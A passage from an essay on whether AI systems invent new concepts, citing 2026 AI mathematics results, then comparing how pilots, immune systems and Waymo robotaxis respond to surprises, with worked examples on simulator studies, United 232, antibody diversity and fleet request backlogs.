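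Cao and Yang accept this as a limited version of concept invention. They object that DreamCoder works only with programs in a formal language, and that its designers supply both the tasks and the check on each answer. DreamCoder also keeps a function only if the function helps with the tasks it has already solved, so it would discard the concept in the example with five tasks. Cao and Yang place DreamCoder one level below the top in their ranking of how independently systems innovate. They think no system has yet reached the top level, which requires a system to invent concepts across many subjects and revise its own standards for judging them.

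They support this with a thought experiment. Suppose a model that has never been trained on mathematics sees scenes with five apples, seven chairs and three people. They claim that no current system would form the concept of a number from these scenes and use it again elsewhere, but they report no experiment. The standard is also very high, since nearly everyone learns to count from somebody else. A delivery robot could cope with many surprises without inventing anything as general as numbers.

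DreamCoder's library is also limited to programs that the starting language could already express. Every function in it abbreviates some combination of the starting operations, so any program that uses the library could be written without it, at greater length. The library makes more of those programs practical to find.

### Is recombination enough?

Many human concepts, including some of Cao and Yang's examples, also abbreviate combinations of other concepts. An eigenvalue of a matrix A is a number λ such that Av = λv for some nonzero vector v. This definition uses only matrices, vectors, numbers and multiplication. In the nineteenth century, Rudolf Clausius defined changes in entropy using heat and temperature, which physicists could already measure. Cao and Yang cite the economist Brian Arthur, who holds that technological innovation is largely the recombination of existing parts and principles.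 They reply that somebody had to invent the parts, but that reply has less force if the parts were also combinations of something simpler.

In the 1970s the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for a stronger version of this view. He held that learning a concept requires testing hypotheses about what it applies to, and that nobody can test a hypothesis they cannot already express. It follows that people can learn only concepts they could have put together from the ones they started with. Critics reply that learning can change a mind in ways other than testing hypotheses. If Fodor was right, the limit would apply to people as well as machines, and it evidently has not prevented people from inventing new things, such as the revolving door.

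The robot's door sensor shows how much a system might achieve by recombining terms it already has. Suppose the sensor reports "open" or "shut" once a second. An ordinary door produces long runs of the same reading, while the reading for a revolving door in use changes every second or two. The robot could use just the old readings, a clock and counting to define a new type of door, one whose reading changes more than ten times a minute. A revolving door is therefore a new combination of familiar terms in the log, even though it lies outside the known space on the map.

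This works only if the robot keeps the log. If it keeps only the latest entry for each door on the map, it cannot work out how a door behaves by recombining those entries. The robot would also need to search its log for such patterns and learn that the new type of door requires a different way of driving. For some concepts, even a full log is not enough. For example, the robot cannot work out a parcel's weight from door readings, so it would need scales.

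*Epistemology of Generative AI* (Levin, 2026) gives a different reason to expect novelty from trained networks. Such a network represents words and other inputs as points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in this space are almost always nearly at right angles. In 768 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them typically differs from zero by only about 0.04. The space therefore has room for a huge number of nearly independent directions, each of which could represent a separate distinction. Levin adds that meaningful text occupies only a thin, smooth surface within the space. A network that has learned this surface can reach meaningful points between its training examples, so he calls novelty "structurally inevitable". He distinguishes this from recombination, which he compares to reshuffling a finite deck of cards.

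Levin's claim that there are more of these directions than atoms in the observable universe seems too high if independence is defined strictly. If the directions have to be at least 80 degrees apart, a standard upper bound allows roughly 10^15 of them in 768 dimensions, compared with about 10^80 atoms. That still allows for many new outputs, but an output nobody has produced before is not necessarily a new concept. A thermometer can also show a temperature it has never shown before. Since the network learned its surface from text that people wrote with existing concepts, the new points on it may be new combinations of those concepts. His argument makes it plausible that networks produce coherent text that is not in their training data, but it does not show that they will produce a concept worth keeping, or recognise one if they do.

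### A step that other mathematicians reused

Mathematics is a good place to look for evidence, because AI systems have solved many open problems there in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős found that a suitable square grid gives slightly more than n such pairs, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for some fixed ε above zero, which refutes the conjecture however small ε is. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the proof and gives an example with ε of about 6 × 10^−38.

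The proof uses number fields, which are number systems made by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the fractions. Adding the square root of −1 gives the field behind Erdős's grid. Earlier mathematicians had counted the relevant numbers within one fixed field, but the model used an infinite sequence of fields of growing degree, a measure of how much larger a field is than the fractions. Alon and colleagues call this a novel ingredient but trace the main tools to earlier papers. They also note that others had used such sequences to pack spheres and design codes. Most experts may also have believed the conjecture, which would have given them little reason to look for a counterexample.

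Other mathematicians soon used a similar step to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture says that if one adds or multiplies pairs of numbers from a finite set, either the set of sums or the set of products must be nearly as large as possible. In the same month, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) disproved it in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, using sets taken from fields whose degree grows with the size of the set. Bloom and Sawin had also worked on the *Remarks*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists this paper and four others as research that followed from the model's result.

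This comes closest to a machine introducing something that others now use. The model was answering a question Erdős had posed, and it contributed a way to combine known tools rather than a new term. But by Cao and Yang's test, a method that makes several problems solvable is worth keeping. Mathematicians recognised the method's other uses, so people still filled the verifier gap.

OpenAI's ten further results, published in August, fit the recombination view even better. Mathematicians had long wondered whether all groups (a type of algebraic structure) have a property called soficity, and one of the results shows that some do not. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the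 same time elementary". The mathematician Stephen Miller complained that another of the ten proofs presented an argument from his 2016 paper as new. These results show that recombining ideas can settle a question specialists had left open, and that readers can easily overestimate a proof's novelty if it does not credit its sources.

### Successes and failures on the same list

Announcements of solved problems do not show how many attempts failed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) therefore fixed the list of problems beforehand. Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026 and that he thought interesting and difficult. Five AI models each got one attempt per problem, with a budget of 300 dollars and up to 72 hours. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and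 the other four models solved none.

The score may underestimate the models, because a model that finds a correct argument may still fail to translate it into Lean. The list also leaves out problems AI systems had already solved, so it contains few that were easy for them. Even so, the result suggests that current models can rarely settle a famous problem on demand at that price.

Solving one of these problems still would not prove that a model had a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a model cannot copy the answer to an open problem, but that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. Experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one. Their scoring records only whether the proof is valid.

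### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it had divided into 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant.

Mathematicians have checked only part of this work. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre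 errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A Lean proof shows that a formal statement is true, but not that the accompanying paper proves it the same way. In September, OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof that it said solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the paper and the Lean proof do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean proof probably solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

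This matters for concepts as well as correctness, because people can reuse an idea only if they can find it in the proof. Infobae reports that one mathematician could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, and that another called some of the texts AI garbage. A proof that nobody can follow may settle its question without giving anyone a new way to think about other questions.

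People had posed nearly all the well-known problems in the release and supplied the terms in which to state them. Some of the other questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the model did pose them, it did a part of research that Cao and Yang think AI systems still leave to people. But it could have done so by varying existing problems, without forming any new concepts.

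Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures do not measure how many of AI's ideas other researchers have adopted.

### How varied are the ideas?

Cao and Yang cite studies which found that research ideas from language models cluster in a narrow range, and that most combine or synthesise existing ideas. Human researchers' ideas follow a different pattern. If recombination can produce most of the novelty that matters, this narrowness may be a bigger problem than the lack of new primitives. A thousand copies of a model may search much faster than one, but all in the same places. Science has relied on different people following different hunches, partly because nobody could tell in advance which would work.

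A mathematical idea can take decades to become useful in another field. Mathematicians developed the theory of matrices in the 1850s, and it became essential to quantum physics in the 1920s. One of OpenAI's manuscripts may contain a construction that other fields will eventually need, but a few weeks of checking cannot show whether it does.

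## How pilots, immune systems and robotaxis respond to surprises

Pilots, immune systems and driverless taxis all face surprises they cannot put off, and they prepare for them differently. A pilot whose engine fails may have only seconds to respond, so airlines rehearse emergencies with their crews. The body makes a huge variety of antibodies at random and multiplies the ones that work. Robotaxi companies program their cars for known problems and keep people on call to help with the rest.

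### The same emergency without a warning

In 2013 the psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published a test of how well rehearsal prepares pilots for emergencies. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots through emergencies in a realistic simulator. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, these were an engine failure on take-off, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about the study, reports that all 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies happened as they had in training. When the same emergencies happened in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

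The pilots may have done worse because they were surprised, or because the new circumstances were harder. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, separated these explanations by giving 20 pilots the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. Some pilots had the surprise first and others second. To mislead them, the researchers said this part of the session was about illusions of movement. Just as the stall began, they asked the pilot to look down at a scale beside the throttles and rate how sick he felt.

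The next table shows how many of the 20 pilots carried out each part of the recovery procedure properly.

| Part of the procedure | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle early | 11 | 6 |
| Start by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Keep the nose down long enough to prevent another stall warning | 10 | 5 |
| Adjust the trim to help hold the nose down | 9 | 3 |

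The pilots took an average of 2.0 seconds to respond when they had been warned and 4.1 seconds when they had not, though some of the delay must have come from looking at the sickness scale. All of them recovered safely both times. They had practised only briefly, so Landman and colleagues could not rule out that thorough training would remove the difference.

The stall itself was familiar, and the pilots had just practised the procedure, but they had to recognise that it applied. One said afterwards that he had a different "mental image" of what was coming and "had to switch". Prior knowledge can therefore fail in a familiar situation if a person expects a different one.

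General flying experience may not stop surprise from impairing pilots' performance. Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, compared university students, private pilots and commercial pilots in a simulator. Participants flew worse when engine failures and stalls were unexpected, and she found no significant difference between the three levels of expertise. The study was small, though, and could easily have missed a difference.

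### Does varied practice help?

Casner advised varying the drills and sometimes taking pilots by surprise. Dutch researchers later tried this with 20 airline pilots, who spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft. Ten knew what would fail and mostly repeated identical runs. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the type of fault, its timing and the wind kept changing.

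All 20 then flew a circuit in which one engine slowly lost power and the rudder later became much weaker. Neither group had practised this combination. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway. Of the ten with predictable practice, two landed on the runway and four lost control in the air.

However, the pilots with varied practice took longer to identify faults while they were learning. The practice also did not seem to help with every surprise. In another test, the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low. The pilots with varied practice took an average of 118 seconds to identify the fault and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The varied group had probably learned how an aircraft behaves when its engines push unevenly, rather than a general skill of coping with the unexpected. The test flights took place soon after the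 practice, so they don't show how long the benefit lasts.

Pilots may still be able to learn a more general skill. The Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) worked with the airline KLM on a short routine that pilots could use after any surprise. NLR's *Startle Effect Management* describes a trial with 40 KLM pilots, who became better at collecting information after an unexpected event. They would have needed more repetition for the training to stay effective. Collecting information is a good first step when almost anything goes wrong, but the crew still has to work out what to do with it.

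### A flight with no procedure

Airlines can't write a procedure for everything. *Problem Solving/Decision Making and Procedures for Unexpected Events* (Pruchnicki, Key and Rao, 2019) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration no longer thinks it possible to forecast every way an aircraft's mechanical systems might fail. One of the flights the paper mentions is United Airlines 232.

On 19 July 1989 this DC-10 was flying from Denver to Chicago when a large disk in its tail engine broke apart. The pilots moved the control surfaces by hydraulic pressure, and the aircraft had three separate hydraulic systems in case one or two failed. The debris cut the lines of two systems, and the third lost its fluid because parts of it were attached to the broken engine. The designers had considered the loss of all three so unlikely that no procedure existed for it. The crew radioed the airline's engineers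 for help, but they had nothing to suggest.

The aircraft began to roll to the right. The captain, Al Haynes, reduced power on the left engine and increased it on the right, and the right wing slowly came up. Adding power on both engines tended to raise the nose, and reducing power tended to lower it. Denny Fitch, a DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger, came forward and took over the throttles so the others could concentrate on the rest of the flight. The nose kept rising and falling in slow waves, and Fitch had to adjust the power before each wave peaked.

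The crew kept the aircraft in the air for about 44 minutes and reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa. They were flying at about 215 knots, much faster than normal, and a wing hit the ground first. The aircraft broke up and caught fire. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

The crew improvised the method of steering, but they already knew the principles behind it. Pilots learn that uneven thrust turns an aircraft. After a Japanese airliner lost its hydraulics in 1985, Fitch had wondered about flying with throttles alone, and by his account he had tried it in a simulator. Haynes also gave much of the credit to training in which United's crews learned to share work and question the captain. The crew followed existing procedures for many other tasks, such as dumping fuel and preparing the passengers.

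Steering with the throttles was a new use for familiar equipment. The crew didn't have to predict exactly how the damaged aircraft would respond, because they could change the power and watch what happened. But feedback was not enough to make the landing safe. Pilots who later tried to land this way in a simulator could not do it reliably, and accident investigators concluded that training crews for it was impractical. NASA engineers then built the crew's improvised technique into software that adjusts the engines automatically, and in 1995 a test pilot used it to land an MD-11, the successor to the DC-10.

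### Antibodies to artificial chemicals

The immune system can respond to a new threat without anything like a pilot's understanding of flight. In the early twentieth century the immunologist Karl Landsteiner attached small synthetic chemicals to proteins and injected them into rabbits. The rabbits made antibodies (proteins that stick to a target and help the body remove it) against chemicals that had never existed outside a laboratory. Some bound one compound much better than another that differed only in the position of a group of atoms on a ring.

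The body makes a huge assortment of antibodies before it meets their targets, then multiplies the cells whose antibodies happen to fit. It was hard to believe that rabbits had inherited a design for each of these antibodies, and Linus Pauling and other chemists mistakenly suggested that the target acted as a mould and the antibody folded around it.

Each of these cells, called B cells, builds its own antibody gene by cutting and joining segments of DNA. For the larger of the antibody's two chain types, a person inherits roughly 40 usable segments of one kind, 23 of a second and 6 of a third. A cell picks one of each, which allows 40 × 23 × 6 = 5,520 combinations. The smaller chain has about 320, so there are about 1.8 million possible pairs (5,520 × 320). Enzymes also add and remove DNA letters at random where the segments join. This raises the number of possible antibodies to at least 100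 billion by common estimates, although people have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes.

The process is wasteful. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so a random change in length makes the rest of the gene unusable about two-thirds of the time. The body also destroys, inactivates or alters many cells whose antibodies stick to its own tissues.

When a B cell's antibody fits an invader, the cell can start to multiply. If it divides three times a day, it will have about 33,000 descendants after five days. Their antibody genes mutate roughly a million times faster than other genes, and the cells with better-fitting antibodies get more help to keep dividing. After a few weeks, the antibodies fit much more tightly. Some of the cells survive for years, so the body responds faster if the same invader returns.

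Like the coconut robot's random search, the first fit between an antibody and a target depends on luck, but the body tries so many antibodies at once that a fit is likely. After that, selection can build on each improvement in fit.

### What the immune system inherits

The immune system has built-in assumptions and can't respond to everything. Landsteiner's chemicals were new, but they had shapes and electric charges, like every molecule that antibodies had bound before. In the terms of the ten doors, they were new cases within a known space. Evolution had provided a way to search that space without examining each point in advance. No antibody can help with a threat of another kind, such as radiation.

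The body also has inherited ways of judging when to attack. Some receptors detect molecules common in the outer layers of bacteria. When researchers inject a pure protein, the response is often weak unless they add something that irritates the tissue or resembles a microbe. The immunologist Charles Janeway called this his field's "dirty little secret" in 1989. He proposed that these inherited receptors must signal an infection before the rest of the system responds fully. Random variation provides an antibody that fits the target, and more general, inherited knowledge helps determine whether the target is dangerous.

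The method fails when an infection moves faster than the search. A first antibody response usually takes a week or more, and some bacterial infections can kill within a day or two. Other microbes change during the search. The parasite that causes sleeping sickness keeps switching its protein coat, so antibodies to the previous coat no longer work. HIV also mutates quickly, and it destroys the helper cells that many other immune cells depend on.

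An immune response to the wrong target can be as harmful as a slow one. In type 1 diabetes the immune system attacks the cells that make insulin, and in an allergy it responds to something harmless, such as peanuts. Successful responses to past infections can also hinder the response to a new one. When a new strain of influenza resembles an old one, the body may mostly produce antibodies that fit the old strain, even if they fit the new one less well.

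### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025) reports that hundreds of traffic lights went out. Most of the city's driverless taxis belonged to Waymo. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, some with passengers inside.

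Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it operated on a smaller scale, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars blocked already crowded streets while they waited for an answer.

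Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each needs help on average once in every 100 minutes of driving. That makes about 10 requests a minute. If the staff can answer 20 a minute and the requests are independent of one another, more than 20 will arrive in fewer than 0.2% of minutes, so the staff seem to have plenty of spare capacity.

If a power cut makes every car send a request once every 25 minutes of driving, the staff face 40 requests a minute and fall behind. Waiting cars don't send new requests, so the queue stops growing when half the fleet is in it. The 500 cars still moving then send 20 requests a minute, which is the most the staff can answer, and each new request waits 25 minutes. The company could prevent the queue by doubling the staff, or by letting cars cross without sending a request in half of these cases.

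Waymo chose the second kind of remedy, saying it would give the cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but people will also have fewer chances to correct a car that has misjudged a junction.

During the power cut, the company also paused the service and told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that police and fire crews were directing traffic by hand and normal service had resumed by Sunday evening.

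Waymo says its cars got past more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Only hundreds of lights were out, so this figure must count each crossing separately. The cars' knowledge of dark signals seems to have been mostly good enough. The company doesn't report how many cars got stuck or how long they waited, so its account can't show how often the fallback failed.

A robotaxi accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows a different problem with fallbacks. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, another robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was programmed to do in such cases, and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in traffic, but here the right response depended on detecting that a person was under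 the car.

### When one cause defeats every backup

In both the hydraulic failure and the robotaxi backlog, engineers had provided more capacity than they expected to need, but a single event used it all up. The second designer of the office robot made a similar mistake by assuming that the ten doors open and shut independently. If a power cut shuts all the doors, finding every door shut is at least as likely as a power cut.

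Spare parts and spare staff therefore help most if the same event is unlikely to disable or overload them all. Random variation gives the immune system some of this protection, because a microbe that escapes one antibody may not escape another. But HIV can get round much of this variety by attacking the helper cells. Ashby's law requires enough different responses, and adding more robotaxis of the same type doesn't add any if they all stop and wait.

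The United crew had spare capacity because Fitch happened to be on board. With him at the throttles, the other three pilots could deal with the radio, the damage and the landing. His experience also differed from theirs. An airline couldn't justify carrying an extra instructor on every flight for such rare events, so it has to decide which kinds of spare capacity are worth paying for. A company can keep extra staff on call for its robotaxis more cheaply, because one group can serve a whole city.

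Fast feedback is useful only if the system can survive being wrong. The immune system loses a few cells when an antibody doesn't fit, whereas a pilot who tries the wrong thing may crash. Simulators let pilots make such mistakes safely. Three of the Dutch pilots with varied practice lost control of the roll during training, which may have helped them avoid the same mistake in the test. A real flight offers fewer chances to experiment, but Haynes and Fitch could still make small changes and correct them. A car waiting at a dark signal learns little unless somebody answers its request for help.

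The main advantage cars have over aircraft is that they can stop in a safe state, which can allow more time to work out a response. A robotaxi can usually park if it does so before the streets fill up. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its crew must keep it under control while they work out what is wrong. The body also has to search for an antibody while the infection continues.

### Remembered successes

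Famous rescues are a poor guide to how often improvisation works. Along with United 232, Pruchnicki and colleagues discuss the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009, a Qantas flight whose engine exploded, and the Apollo 13 Moon mission. They also list crews who responded badly, but they admit that researchers have not settled how to measure the ability to adapt. If people call a crew adaptable only because its flight ended well, they can't then use adaptability to explain why it ended well.

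Other flights that lost their hydraulics had very different outcomes. The crew of Japan Airlines 123, the flight that had made Fitch wonder, also used the engines to control their aircraft and kept it in the air for about half an hour before it hit a mountain, killing 520 of the 524 people on board. In 2003 a missile hit a cargo aircraft over Baghdad, and its crew of three landed it with engine power alone. The Japan Airlines aircraft had lost most of its tail fin and the cargo aircraft had a badly damaged wing, so the outcomes do not show which crew improvised better.

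Luck mattered in Sioux City as well. The crash happened in daylight and good weather, while local hospitals were changing shifts and had extra staff. Members of the Air National Guard were on duty at the airport. Haynes counted luck among the main reasons so many people survived.

With robotaxis, people are more likely to remember the failures. People film a car that stops across a junction, but not one that crosses a dark junction normally. The immune systems that biologists can study come from animals that survived long enough to reproduce, and the infections that killed the others left few records. To find out which preparations work best, researchers would need to compare systems that met similar surprises, including cases that ended badly and cases that nobody noticed. The simulator experiments do this on a small scale, but only with surprises the researchers had thought of.
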